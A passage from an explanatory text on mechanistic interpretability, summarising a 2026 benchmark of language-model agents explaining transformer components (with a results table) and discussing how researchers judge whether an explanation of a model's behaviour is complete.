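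Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested models newer than GPT-4 on real components. Their benchmark has 163 components from 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. An agent observes a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal by changing activations. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again.

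| Model | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 80% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 62% |

The stronger models usually based their first proposals on their observations. Failures came more often from testing, when plans were incomplete, code crashed or the agent never resolved its proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code runs failed. So when an agent reports that it found no counterexample, it is worth checking that the test ran.

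Both benchmarks grade the final description. They don't report how often an agent wrongly rejects a correct explanation, the figure needed to judge a search that rejects nearly everything.

### When may an explanation be called complete?

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines an explanation of a model's behaviour as approximately complete if the behaviour survives when a tester replaces everything outside the explanation with baseline values. The definition applies only to that behaviour and that kind of replacement. This test resembles the one that kept only copy suppression in head 10.7. The book also warns that a minimal explanation may leave out parts that matter on rare inputs, so an explanation can pass on ordinary text and still have counterexamples.

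Researchers have not agreed on a standard for judging explanations. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so it is hard to say when one is complete.

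*Position* asks authors who make a causal claim to name the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and state how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. A high completeness score doesn't replace these steps, because the score depends on the same assumptions. Hu and colleagues prefer a procedure that researchers repeat as evidence comes in, and reject a fixed checklist.

For the strict claim about a single component, completeness means that no counterexample exists in the stated range. Testers can't establish this except for small finite sets like Somani's. They can instead report an upper limit on the error rate for a stated kind of text and threshold, the targeted searches they tried, and how those searches performed on known cases.
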